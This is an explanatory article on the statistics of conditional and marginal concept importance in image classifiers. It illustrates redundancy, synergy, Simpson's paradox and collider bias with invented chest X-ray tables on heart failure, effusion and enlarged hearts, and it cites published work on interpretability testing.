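# Conditional importance of concepts: whether one finding matters to an image classifier once another is present

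## What does it mean to say that a finding matters to a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and gives a score for each category its developers chose, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". People who rely on the score often want to know which properties of the image it depends on. Researchers use the word "concept" for a property that a person can name, such as stripes on an animal or fluid around a lung. A concept is marginally important to the classifier if the score varies with it across all images, whatever else they show. It is conditionally important if the score still varies with it among images that are alike in some other named respect. Signs of disease tend to occur together, so a concept in medical images can easily be important in one sense but not the other.

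### From an image to a prediction

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024), a paper on testing the importance of concepts, describes a classifier as two functions applied one after the other. An encoder f turns the image X into a list of numbers, the representation H = f(X). A second function g turns H into the prediction Ŷ = g(H) (read "Y-hat"), which is the score for one class.

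For chest X-rays, *C2A* (Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) starts from DenseNet-121, a common network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces 1,024 measurements at each of 49 positions on a coarse grid. The standard design averages each measurement over the grid, leaving 1,024 numbers for the whole image, and uses them to compute a separate probability for each disease or sign on its list. Nobody decides what any of these numbers stands for, and a radiologist could not interpret them by reading them. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images, and whatever numbers help with that end up in H.

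### Why clinicians ask about findings

The most widely used explanation in radiology is the saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. It shows where those regions are, but not which finding in them affects the score. A bright patch at the base of the left lung could mean that the score depends on fluid there, on the border of a large heart next to it, or on a cable crossing the image. The maps can also mark the wrong regions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. Several saliency methods still produced similar maps, apparently because the maps followed edges and textures in the image.

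A question about a concept avoids the first of these difficulties, because the meaning is already in the question. The review's example is "Is this model using the pleural effusion to predict malignancy?" Teneggi and Sulam imagine a radiologist who wants to know whether a model used the size and spiky outline of a lung nodule. Concepts also make the computation easier. An image has more than 100,000 pixels, while a user may care about 20 concepts, and it is far easier to estimate how 20 concepts vary together than how all the pixels do.

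Some concepts are findings, meaning that a clinician would put them in a report, but an auditor may care even more about concepts that aren't. According to the review, models for pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung) have relied on the chest drains used to treat it. Such a model looks accurate until it is tested on untreated patients. A drain therefore counts as a concept here, even though it isn't a finding. A concept's recorded value for an image is its concept score Z_j. The score can be binary (present or absent) or graded, and it can come from a radiologist or another model.

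### A classifier for heart failure

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on its chest X-rays to flag heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. This example uses two ordinary findings, as defined in *CXR-LanIC* (2025), a paper describing an interpretable chest X-ray classifier. An enlarged heart is at least half as wide as the chest, and a pleural effusion is fluid in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall.

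A radiologist asks whether effusion matters to the classifier, meaning whether patients with an effusion get different scores from patients without one. She can already see when a heart is enlarged, so she then asks whether an effusion still makes any difference to the score among patients with enlarged hearts.

For one real product, the formula shows whether a finding matters, without any statistical test. Garza-Frias, Kaviani and colleagues (2024), in *Early Detection of Heart Failure with Autonomous AI-Based Model Using Chest Radiographs*, studied software from Qure.AI, where several of them worked. Its heart failure index is a weighted sum of two estimates, the probability of an enlarged heart and the probability of an effusion. As long as the weight on effusion is not zero, the index changes with the effusion probability even among patients with the same probability of an enlarged heart.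 The invented classifier has no such formula. Like many tools in radiology, it goes from pixels to score through a representation that nobody can read, so the radiologist has to work from its behaviour on many patients.

### How radiologists read one finding in the light of another

Her narrower question follows from how doctors already read these images. An effusion alone does little to narrow the diagnosis, since Rahman (2025), in *Pleural Effusion*, a reference article for physicians, counts more than 50 causes, including pneumonia, cancer and cirrhosis. An enlarged heart alone is also ambiguous. It is the most frequent X-ray sign of heart failure, but only about half of the patients with heart failure had it in the studies that *Diagnosing Lung Abnormalities Related to Heart Failure* collects, and high blood pressure or valve disease can also enlarge a heart.

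The two findings are more telling together, and what they suggest depends on how the effusion is distributed between the two sides. *Pleural effusions in cardiovascular disease* (2000), a clinical review, considers patients with an enlarged heart and symptoms and signs that fit heart failure. If such a patient has an effusion on the right side only, or effusions of similar size on both sides, the likely cause is failure of the left side of the heart. An enlarged heart with an effusion on the left side only may instead point to disease of the pericardium, the sac around the heart. Similarly, MDedge's *alerting sign enlarged cardiac silhouette* reports that a newly enlarged, globe-shaped heart shadow with a mainly left-sided effusion suggests fluid in that sac, which would itself enlarge the shadow.

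Treatment depends on these combinations. Rahman advises doctors to sample the fluid with a needle in almost every patient with a new effusion large enough to matter. The main exception is a patient with heart failure whose effusions are symmetric and who has no chest pain or fever. The clinical review cautions that pneumonia or a clot in the lung can cause an effusion in someone who also has heart failure.

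So a doctor who already knows that the heart is enlarged still learns something from the effusion. The clinical literature doesn't guarantee that a classifier's score will respond to the effusion too, though it is reasonable to hope that a good classifier's will. The literature describes patients and their diseases, and the classifier may have learned something else.

### The statistical terms

The hospital's classifier always gives the same image the same score, so probability here describes which patients come in. Both the score and the findings vary across a population of patients, and one can ask whether they vary together.

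Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. A classifier's score is independent of effusion if its scores have the same distribution among patients with an effusion as among patients without one. Gogineni and colleagues computed from CheXpert, a public collection of more than 223,000 training X-rays, that 48% of the images labelled with an enlarged heart were also labelled with an effusion. To tell whether the two findings are linked, we also need the percentage among images without an enlarged heart.

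Two quantities are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one adds no information about the other. For the classifier's score Ŷ and a concept Z_j, this means P(Ŷ | Z_j, Z_S) = P(Ŷ | Z_S), where Z_S is the conditioning set, the concepts whose values are fixed. In the example, the score is independent of effusion given heart size if the distribution of scores is the same with and without effusion, both among patients with enlarged hearts and among patients with normal hearts. Each of these groups is a stratum. The radiologist asked a narrower question, about only the stratum with enlarged hearts.

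The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test may reject, usually that some difference or effect is absent. Here it is the claim that effusion makes no difference to the score once heart size is fixed.

A *p-value* is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. A small p-value means that the hospital would rarely see a gap in scores as large as the one it saw by chance if effusion made no difference. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.

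*Type I error.* The usual rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a threshold α, often 0.05. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The hospital would make one if it told the radiologist that effusion matters to the classifier given heart size when it does not. A valid test keeps the probability of a Type I error at or below α.

The *power* of a test is its probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Here, it is the hospital's chance of detecting that effusion matters to the classifier among patients with enlarged hearts, if it does. Fixing heart size splits the patients into smaller groups, which can leave the test with little power. A test with little power often misses real effects, so a failure to find an effect of effusion may be due to the small sample.

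Most audits test many concepts at once, and each test has its own chance of a Type I error. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a typical correction. With K concepts, it rejects the null hypothesis that a concept's importance score is zero only when the p-value is below 0.05/K, or 0.0025 for 20 concepts. The p-values themselves are more open to doubt, because they come from a t-test on importance scores recomputed over repeated resamplings of one set of images. Unless the average score is exactly zero, the p-value of such a test tends to shrink as the number of resamplings grows, even though no new patients have been added, and a strict threshold does not fix this.

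Importance can also be global or local. Global importance concerns a population of images, as in every definition so far, while local importance concerns the prediction for one image. Effusion might matter globally to the hospital's classifier but make no difference for a man whose very large heart has already pushed his score to the top of the scale. Some explanation methods work on single cases and others on a cohort. A radiologist with one patient usually wants to know local importance, even when only global importance has been published.

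### The disease and the classifier's output

The true label Y records whether the patient has the disease, and the prediction Ŷ is the classifier's output. "Effusion matters in heart failure" can be a claim about either, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

The study by Garza-Frias and colleagues shows both relations. They compared 413 patients diagnosed with heart failure within a year of the X-ray with 704 who were not. The average effusion probability was 0.678 in the first group and 0.369 in the second; for an enlarged heart, the averages were 0.537 and 0.487. These figures relate the findings to Y. They would have been the same if the company had given effusion a weight of zero in its index, because separate algorithms compute the finding probabilities before the index is calculated. The weights relate effusion to Ŷ. Ŷ often differed from Y. At the study's threshold,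 the index flagged 222 of the 704 patients who had no later diagnosis, which did not surprise the researchers, since both findings occur without heart failure.

Researchers choose what counts as Y. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Chest radiographs in congestive heart failure*, used the blood level of B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that a strained heart releases, as their marker of the disease. Garza-Frias and colleagues used a clinical diagnosis within a year. Switching from one marker to the other could change how closely effusion tracks "heart failure" in the same images, but the scores of an already trained classifier would not change.

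A finding can be related to the disease but not to the classifier's output. Suppose the hospital's classifier measured only the width of the heart. Among patients with hearts of equal width, its scores would be the same with or without an effusion, however much an effusion raised those patients' odds of heart failure. The opposite happens with shortcuts, which are concepts that predict the label in the training data but are not evidence of disease. The radiology review describes mammography models that learned the image characteristics of one manufacturer's machines because these happened to correlate with the training labels. The models did worse on other equipment. The output of such a model could still vary with the make of the machine at a clinic where the make is unrelated to who has cancer.

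Papers confuse the two relations fairly easily, in part because some explanation methods substitute one for the other. Teneggi and Sulam point to post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which fit a linear formula from concept scores to labels and use its coefficients to measure importance. They argue that this tests whether the true label Y depends on a concept given the others, and that the result describes the new formula, not the original classifier. Conditional importance, as defined at the outset, is a relation to Ŷ. Some studies of medical images report a relation to Y under much the same name, so their results describe the disease or the dataset more directly than they describe any model.

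## When do the marginal and the conditional answer disagree?

An effusion can matter to the classifier across all patients but not among those with enlarged hearts, or the reverse. Small tables with invented figures show why. In these examples the classifier either flags an image or doesn't, which keeps the arithmetic short.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays. The heart is enlarged in 400 of them, and 240 of these also show an effusion. Of the 600 images with a normal-sized heart, 60 show an effusion. The table gives the number of images that each of two possible classifiers flags for heart failure.

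| Images | Number | Version 1 flags | Version 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, effusion | 240 | 192 (80%) | 216 (90%) |
| Enlarged heart, no effusion | 160 | 128 (80%) | 104 (65%) |
| Normal heart, effusion | 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Normal heart, no effusion | 540 | 54 (10%) | 54 (10%) |
| All with effusion | 300 | 198 (66%) | 222 (74%) |
| All without effusion | 700 | 182 (26%) | 158 (23%) |

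### Redundancy

Version 1 responds only to heart size, so within each heart size the flag rate is the same with or without an effusion. Someone who compared only the bottom two rows would still conclude that effusion matters a lot, because the flag rate is 66% with an effusion and 26% without.

The 40-point gap comes from the mix of patients. Of the 300 images with an effusion, 80% also have an enlarged heart, against 23% of the 700 images without one. If a patient has an effusion, the heart is probably enlarged, and so the classifier probably flagged the image. At a hospital where effusions were equally common in patients with and without an enlarged heart, say 30% of each group, the same classifier would flag 38% of the images with an effusion and 38% of those without. A marginal result therefore depends on the patient population as well as the classifier, and it may not hold at another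 hospital.

Effusion is *redundant* here, meaning that it adds no information about the prediction once we know heart size. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, a stick in a photograph may be marginally important for the class "dog" but irrelevant once we know that the photograph contains a tail and paws. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical version, in which Y equals X₁ and X₂ is X₁ plus a little random noise. X₂ predicts Y well but adds no information once we know X₁. Like most of this literature, the example concerns an outcome Y, but the algebra is the same if we replace Y with a classifier's output.

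The inflation can be large in a neural network too. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing many concepts together, used simulated data in which the true importance of every concept was known. Some concepts had no influence on the network but were correlated with one that did. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of these irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 16 under a marginal measure (the share of variance that a concept accounts for on its own), and by a factor of at most 1.2 under the paper's own measure.

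A conditional analysis can also miss important concepts when they are redundant. Suppose the hospital's records list both "effusion" and "blunted costophrenic angle", the rounding of the sharp corner between ribs and diaphragm when fluid collects there, and the two always occur together. Once either is fixed, the other never varies, so each is conditionally unimportant given the other, even if the pair decides every prediction. An auditor who ruled out both concepts on this basis would miss everything the output depends on. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes this problem for any two highly dependent features. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case: if X₁ and X₂ are always equal and Y is their average, Y is conditionally independent of each given the other, though the formula contains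 both.

Whether a redundant concept should get a low score depends on what the score is for. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, discuss house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. It makes sense to give both low scores if the aim is to find what each contributes uniquely, but not if the aim is to find useful predictors. Ewald and colleagues make a similar distinction. A doctor may want to know which of several blood markers are associated with a disease, or whether it is strictly necessary to measure a particular one. Our radiologist's question is closer to the second, since she can already see the size of the heart.

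### Importance in one stratum

Version 2 flags exactly as many enlarged hearts as Version 1 does (320 of 400) and the same 60 of the others, so a comparison by heart size alone could not tell the two apart. But when the heart is enlarged, Version 2 flags 90% of images with an effusion and 65% of those without, a difference of 25 points. When the heart is normal, effusion makes no difference. (Such independence in one stratum but not another has a name, context-specific independence, and a formal definition that comes with the hypotheses below.)

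The marginal gap is 51 points, which is true of neither group. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, shows where it comes from. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and for two yes-or-no quantities it is zero exactly when they are independent. For any conditioning set,

cov(Ŷ, Z_j) = E[cov(Ŷ, Z_j | Z_S)] + cov(E[Ŷ | Z_S], E[Z_j | Z_S]).

The first term on the right is the average association within strata. The second is the association between strata, which is positive if strata with more effusions also have more flags. Dividing every term by the variance of effusion, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, converts the covariances into percentage points of the marginal gap.

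In Version 1, the within-strata term is zero and the between-strata term is 0.084, which accounts for all 40 points. Version 2 has the same flag rates by heart size, so its between-strata term is the same, but it also has a within-strata term of 0.024, or about 11 points. So roughly four fifths of the apparent importance of effusion in Version 2 is due to heart size. The remaining fifth comes entirely from the patients with enlarged hearts.

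### Synergy

In the opposite disagreement, the marginal answer is no and the conditional answer is yes. This needs a different classifier. Version 3, an asymmetry detector, flags an image when exactly one lung contains an opacity, a white patch where the lung should look dark. Suppose each lung has an opacity in half of 1,000 images, and the two opacities occur independently.

| Left opacity | Right opacity | Images | Version 3 flags |
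|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 250 | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 250 | 250 |
| Absent | Present | 250 | 250 |
| Absent | Absent | 250 | 0 |

Version 3 flags 250 of the 500 images with a left opacity and 250 of the 500 without one, so the left opacity is marginally irrelevant. By symmetry, so is the right one. But when the right lung is clear, a left opacity raises the flag rate from 0 to 100%, and when the right lung has an opacity, a left one lowers it from 100% to 0. These effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average.

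This is *synergy*, where two concepts together determine something that neither reveals alone. Logicians call the rule "exclusive or" (XOR). Ewald et al. and Raskutti et al. both use it to show that a marginally irrelevant feature can be conditionally relevant.

The cancellation is perfect only because each opacity is present in exactly half of the images. If each were present in 20%, which is more realistic for a hospital, Version 3 would flag 80% of the images with a left opacity and 20% of those without, and a marginal comparison would easily show the difference. It still wouldn't show that a left opacity *removes* the flag when the right lung also has an opacity.

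Effects can also cancel without XOR when features are correlated. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) considers two yes-or-no features that agree in 80% of cases, with both present in 40% and both absent in 40%. One of them can affect the output and still show no marginal association with it. For example, suppose the features are an enlarged heart and an effusion, and a classifier's flag rate starts at 40%, rises by 50 points for an enlarged heart and falls by 30 points for an effusion. The flag rate is then 50% among patients with and without an effusion, because an effusion lowers the rate directly but usually comes with an enlarged heart, which raises it by just enough to compensate.

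### When the sign reverses

If effusion's direct effect in that example were a little weaker, the enlarged hearts would more than offset it. Effusion would then seem to raise the flag rate overall while lowering it in every stratum. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

It could happen at our hospital if the classifier measured the width of the heart and pleural fluid sometimes hid the heart's border. In the original 1,000 images, the classifier might flag 70% of enlarged hearts with an effusion and 80% without, and 5% of normal hearts with an effusion and 10% without. An effusion would then make a flag less likely for both enlarged and normal hearts. But the overall flag rate would be 57% with an effusion (171 of 300) and 26% without (182 of 700). Of the 31-point gap, the between-strata term contributes about +37 points and the within-strata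 term about −6.

The same problem arises when comparing hospitals. The best hospital in a region may have the highest death rate because doctors elsewhere send it their sickest patients. Comparing patients who were equally ill on arrival can reverse the ranking, and most people would trust the reversed ranking more.

The conditional answer is not always the one to trust. Babies whose mothers smoke are more often underweight at birth and have a higher death rate overall. Among underweight babies, however, the death rate is lower for those whose mothers smoked. The usual explanation is that smoking is only one cause of low birth weight, and some of the others, such as birth defects, are far more dangerous. An underweight baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have one of those. Holding birth weight fixed therefore makes smoking look protective when it is not.

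### Common effects and selected patients

Birth weight in this example is a common effect, or *collider*, because both smoking and the more dangerous conditions influence it. Fixing a common effect can link two causes that are otherwise unrelated. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, give this as a reason to condition on a few chosen features instead of automatically on all of them.

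In X-rays, the chest drain is an obvious case where the marginal and conditional answers can disagree. Doctors insert one for an effusion as well as for a pneumothorax. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 10% have a pneumothorax and 10% have an effusion, independently of each other. Everyone with either condition gets a drain, and nobody else does. A classifier flags every pneumothorax and responds to nothing else.

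Among all patients, the classifier's flag rate is the same with or without an effusion. It flags 10 of the 100 patients with an effusion and 90 of the 900 without, which is 10% of each group. Of the 190 patients who have a drain, 100 have an effusion, and the classifier flags 10 of them. The other 90 must have a pneumothorax, since they would have no drain otherwise, and it flags all 90. An effusion therefore seems to cut the flag rate from 100% to 10%, though the classifier doesn't respond to effusion at all. The gap disappears if we compare only patients who also match on pneumothorax. A conditional comparison can therefore mislead because of the variables it leaves out as well as those it includes.

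This can happen without anyone choosing a conditioning set. If a research team collected its images on a ward where every patient had a drain, the same 190 patients would be its entire dataset, and the team would report the 90-point gap as a marginal result. Dependence that arises from the way patients enter a sample is called Berkson's paradox, after the statistician Joseph Berkson. Some selection is probably unavoidable in radiology, because doctors order X-rays for a reason and every "marginal" figure from a hospital archive is already conditional on the patient having had one.

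### Is conditional independence the stronger condition?

Neither conditional nor marginal independence implies the other, even though conditional independence has to hold in every stratum and marginal independence only once. In Version 1, effusion is irrelevant in both strata but has a 40-point gap overall. In Version 3, the opposite happens, and a concept that is irrelevant overall matters in at least one stratum.

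*A Note on the Relationship Between Conditional and Unconditional Independence* (Nogales and Pérez, 2017) makes the same point with two diagnostic tests for a disease. In one of its tables, of 8,000 people, the test results are independent overall, yet the tests always agree among the 2,000 healthy people and disagree two times out of three among the 6,000 sick people. In another table, of 18,800 people, the tests are independent among the sick and among the healthy but slightly dependent overall. The second test is positive for 51.2% of people with a negative first test and for 51.0% of those with a positive one. This difference is enough to refute the claim that independence within each group implies independence overall, but it is too small for a clinic to notice. The failure of a logical implication therefore does not show how far apart the marginal and conditional answers will be in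 practice.

Nogales and Pérez also prove exactly what extra condition is needed for conditional independence to imply overall independence. For yes-or-no quantities, it amounts to the between-strata term of the covariance identity being zero. One way to guarantee this is for the concept to be independent of the conditioning set, as at the hospital where 30% of both groups had an effusion. In that special case conditional independence is the stronger condition, and Raskutti and colleagues prove the general result. They also point out that overall independence does not imply conditional independence even then, since the two opacities in an XOR rule like Version 3's are independent. But findings in medical images are seldom independent of one another, and if they were, there would be much less reason to ask the conditional question.

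Some of the confusion may arise because "marginal" does not always refer to the same hypothesis. In *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data*, Blesch, Watson and Wright (2022) define the marginal null hypothesis as independence of a feature from the outcome and all the other features jointly. Under their definition, the marginal null is stronger than the conditional null because it implies the conditional null but is not implied by it. As they acknowledge, rejecting the marginal null does not show whether the feature is related to the outcome, the other features or both. At our hospital, this null would be false even for a classifier that flagged images at random, because effusion and heart size are associated in these patients.

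## How is "given that the other finding is present" written as a hypothesis?

"Conditional" is as ambiguous as "marginal". When the radiologist asks whether effusion matters to the classifier given that the heart is enlarged, she could mean any of several hypotheses, and some can be true while others are false for the same classifier. Version 2 is a good example. It flags 90% of enlarged hearts with an effusion and 65% of those without, but 10% of normal hearts with or without an effusion.

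### One stratum or all of them

Taken literally, her question is only about patients with enlarged hearts. The null hypothesis is then

Ŷ ⟂ Z_effusion | Z_heart = enlarged.

This is false for Version 2, because the two flag rates differ by 25 points. Replacing "enlarged" with "normal" makes the statement true. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues formally defined such context-specific independence in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1996). A context, such as "heart enlarged, drain absent", gives one value for each conditioning variable. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) traces the idea back to a 1993 paper on influence diagrams, which are charts for analysing decisions.

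Boutilier and colleagues studied Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow joins two variables if one depends directly on the other. An arrow is either there or not, so the diagram can't show an influence that exists only in some cases, although the probabilities behind it can. In their example, a variable depends on three yes-or-no variables. Describing this would normally take eight probability distributions, but five are enough because two of the three variables make no difference when the other one is true. Version 2 has the same kind of regularity, since three flag rates describe all four combinations of heart size and effusion.

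Ordinary conditional independence, Ŷ ⟂ Z_effusion | Z_heart, which fixes no value of Z_heart, is a stronger hypothesis because it must hold in every stratum, so it is false for Version 2. If it were true, it would also answer the radiologist's literal question, but when it is false her question remains open, because the prediction could depend on effusion only among normal hearts. Most tests of conditional importance concern this stronger hypothesis, so a reader who learns that effusion is "conditionally important" still doesn't know in which strata it matters.

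### All the other concepts on the list

Teneggi and Sulam define importance through three null hypotheses. Their global hypothesis is Ŷ ⟂ Z_j, which is the marginal question. Their global conditional hypothesis is

Ŷ ⟂ Z_j | Z_{-j},

where Z_{-j} stands for every concept on the user's list except j. If the list contains only heart size and effusion, this is the every-stratum hypothesis again. With a longer list, the answer can change.

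Suppose the hospital also records pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lung tissue itself, as opposed to the space around the lung. The flags that Version 2 gives to the 400 enlarged hearts might break down like this:

| Effusion | Oedema | Images | Version 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 192 | 192 (100%) |
| Present | Absent | 48 | 24 (50%) |
| Absent | Present | 48 | 48 (100%) |
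| Absent | Absent | 112 | 56 (50%) |

The totals are still 216 of 240 with an effusion and 104 of 160 without. But the 25-point gap is now entirely due to oedema, which is more common in patients who have an effusion. If the flag rate for normal hearts is 10% regardless of the other findings, effusion is conditionally unimportant given the rest of the list.

Effusion therefore matters to the same classifier when the list has two concepts but not when it has three. Neither result is wrong, but a report that calls effusion conditionally unimportant should include the list. Boutilier and colleagues' notation also allows some variables to have a fixed value while others range over all their values. The hypothesis Ŷ ⟂ Z_effusion | Z_oedema, Z_heart = enlarged applies only to patients with enlarged hearts, and the comparison is between patients with the same oedema status. It would be closer to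 what many radiologists want than fixing all the variables or none of them.

### One patient's findings

Teneggi and Sulam's local conditional hypothesis concerns the concept scores z of one particular image. The user picks a set S of concepts and a concept j outside it. Let Ŷ_S be the prediction for a representation drawn at random from those that share this image's scores on S, and let Ŷ_{S∪{j}} be the same with the score on j held fixed too. The null hypothesis is that the two predictions have the same distribution:

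Ŷ_{S∪{j}} ≟ Ŷ_S (in distribution).

Suppose S contains only heart size. Version 2 flags 80% of all enlarged hearts and 90% of those with an effusion, so for a patient with both findings, the effusion raises the rate by 10 points. It flags 65% of enlarged hearts without an effusion, so for a patient with only an enlarged heart, the absence of an effusion lowers the rate by 15 points. It flags 10% of normal hearts with or without an effusion, so the null hypothesis is true for any patient with a normal heart.

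The comparison is with the average of the stratum, not with the opposite finding. For a concept that is either present or absent, both comparisons give the same null hypothesis, because the average lies between the rates for patients with and without the concept and so equals one rate only if it equals both (provided that the stratum contains both kinds of patient). The local hypothesis is then the same as context-specific independence in the patient's own stratum.

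A graded concept can be locally unimportant for one patient and still matter in his stratum. Suppose small, medium and large effusions are equally common in the stratum, and a classifier flags 60% of the small ones, 80% of the medium ones and 100% of the large ones. The average flag rate is then 80%, the same as the rate for medium effusions. Effusion is therefore locally unimportant for a patient with a medium effusion, even though the flag rate clearly depends on its size.

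"Local" also promises slightly more than the definition delivers. The image enters only through its concept scores, so two patients with the same scores on S and j get the same answer even if the classifier gives them very different predictions. (Teneggi and Sulam test all three hypotheses sequentially, gathering evidence one draw at a time.)

### Why a look at the weights does not settle the matter

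Ŷ and Z_j can be independent even though both are functions of the same representation H, but checking whether they are requires data. Teneggi and Sulam compute a concept score as Z_j = ⟨c_j, H⟩, where c_j is a list of numbers that represents the concept as a direction, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the classifier is linear, its prediction has the same form, Ŷ = ⟨w, H⟩, where w contains its weights. When ⟨w, c_j⟩ = 0, the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), and moving H along the concept direction leaves the prediction unchanged. This doesn't establish that the concept is unimportant, because Ŷ and Z_j can still vary together across images.

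Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other.

The first half of the proof uses a random point H on the surface of a sphere of radius one. The prediction is H's first coordinate, and the concept score is its second. These directions are orthogonal, but the squares of all the coordinates must add up to one. If the concept score is 0.9, the prediction must lie between about −0.44 and 0.44, whereas if the concept score is 0, the prediction can be anything from −1 to 1. The concept score therefore carries information about the prediction, but an auditor who computed only their correlation would miss it, because the correlation is zero.

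The other half needs a concept that the weights respond to but that is independent of the prediction. The construction tosses a coin to decide whether H has a positive or negative component along the concept direction, then picks the rest of H so that the prediction is the same either way. A simpler example, without the restriction to a sphere, uses two independent quantities A and B. Let H = (A, B − A), and let the classifier add the two numbers, so that the prediction is B. If the concept score is the first number, A, then it is independent of the prediction even though the classifier gives it a weight of one.

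The intuition is right when the coordinates of H are independent normal variables with equal variance, but there is little reason to expect that of a trained network. Whether a concept is statistically important depends on how representations vary across patients, and the weights contain no information about that.

Weights are more informative if the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores themselves, as in Qure.AI's heart failure index. Teneggi and Sulam note that concept j is then conditionally irrelevant given the others exactly when its weight is zero. This equivalence holds only if the concept can still vary once the others are fixed.

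### Letting the user choose the conditioning set

Our radiologist wants to fix heart size, not every concept in the hospital's database. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, define a measure for questions like hers. They work with models that take named features as inputs, such as age or blood pressure. To measure the importance of feature X_j relative to a chosen set G, they replace its value with a random one that is plausible given the features in G, and see how much worse the model does:

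RFI_j^G = (average loss with the replaced value) − (average loss with the real value).

If G is empty, the measure is permutation feature importance, where the replacement ignores all other features. If G contains all the other features, the measure is conditional feature importance. G can also include variables that the model never received, such as the hospital ward. Results for one set don't carry over to another. Ewald and colleagues point out that conditioning on all the other features is unsuitable for learning about association given a smaller set. Software now lets users choose G, for example the R package that Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe in *xplainfi*.

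The idea carries over to an image classifier as the hypothesis Ŷ ⟂ Z_j | Z_S, where the user chooses S. The measure doesn't carry over directly, because effusion is not an input that anyone can overwrite. The measure also depends on the loss, and therefore on the true outcome Y as well as the prediction.

In one simulation, König and colleagues fitted a linear model with three inputs, one of which was related to the outcome only through a background variable C that the model never received. This input had a weight of 0.67 in the model, but its importance relative to C was zero. Among cases with the same C, swapping the input's value for another plausible one changed individual predictions but made them no worse on average. The hypothesis that the prediction is independent of this input given C would still be false, because changing the input changes the prediction.

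A positive value can also be misleading. Suppose two features are always equal and unrelated to the outcome, and a model adds their difference to its prediction. The difference is always zero, so it doesn't change the predictions. If G is empty, replacing one feature breaks the link between the two, and the predictions get worse. The feature then appears important although it is unrelated to the outcome. König and colleagues prove that a positive value cannot arise this way when G contains all the other features.

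### Fixing the true label

One variable that König and colleagues exclude from G is the label Y. Others condition on it deliberately, with the hypothesis

Ŷ ⟂ Z_j | Y.

In the pneumothorax example, the conditional question is whether patients who really have a pneumothorax get higher scores if they also have a chest drain. A marginal comparison can't separate the effect of the drain from that of the disease, since most patients with a drain have the disease or had it recently.

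In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler justify this choice with a causal argument. If two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The prediction can't cause a feature of the image, because the image comes first. The label could be a common cause, since it affects the image, which contains the feature and is the classifier's input. If the dependence remains once the label is fixed, they conclude that the feature affects the prediction.

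They illustrate this with a network that distinguishes noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross. Seven small pixel patterns occur in every box and in no cross, but the network has room to detect only one. Each of the seven accounts for at least 97.8% of the variance in the network's output. Once the label is fixed, the only variation left comes from the noise, and only the pattern the network had learned is still significantly related to the output. The p-values for the other six range from 0.38 to 0.98.

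Real findings are harder because they are usually linked by more than the label. Suppose 200 of the hospital's patients have heart failure. Of the 120 with an effusion, 100 have an enlarged heart, and of the 80 without an effusion, 50 have an enlarged heart. Version 1, which responds only to heart size, would flag 82 of the 120 patients with an effusion (68%) and 43 of the 80 without (54%). Effusion therefore passes the test for relevance, although Version 1 doesn't respond to it.

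Reimers and colleagues' framework avoids this in theory by dividing the image into the feature of interest and all features independent of it, so whatever effusion reveals about heart size counts as part of effusion. But a radiologist doesn't use the word "effusion" that way. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) apply the method to skin-lesion classifiers in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. They acknowledge that nameable features overlap and that the researcher has to decide what information each one includes. At our hospital, it would be better to hold both the label and heart size fixed.

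The classifier's accuracy also matters. If its yes-or-no output were always correct, all patients with the same label would get the same output, so every concept would be irrelevant given Y, even a drain that determined every output. The box-and-cross network was always correct too, but Reimers and colleagues could still tell the patterns apart because they used its graded score.

Some researchers try to make the hypothesis true instead of testing it. In *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, Pogodin and Deka (2022) penalise a network during training if its features depend on a distracting variable once the label is fixed. They list fairness among the uses, where the distracting variable could be a patient's age. Conditioning on the label allows the features to reflect real differences in how common a disease is between ages, but no other dependence on age.

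### What belongs in the set

The conditioning set should contain what the user already knows or wants to rule out. The radiologist can see heart size, so it belongs in her set. An auditor who suspects that effusion matters only as a proxy for oedema should add oedema. Common effects, such as a drain that can follow either an effusion or a pneumothorax, usually don't belong. Blesch and colleagues recommend using the distinction between "good" and "bad" control variables from causal inference as a guide.

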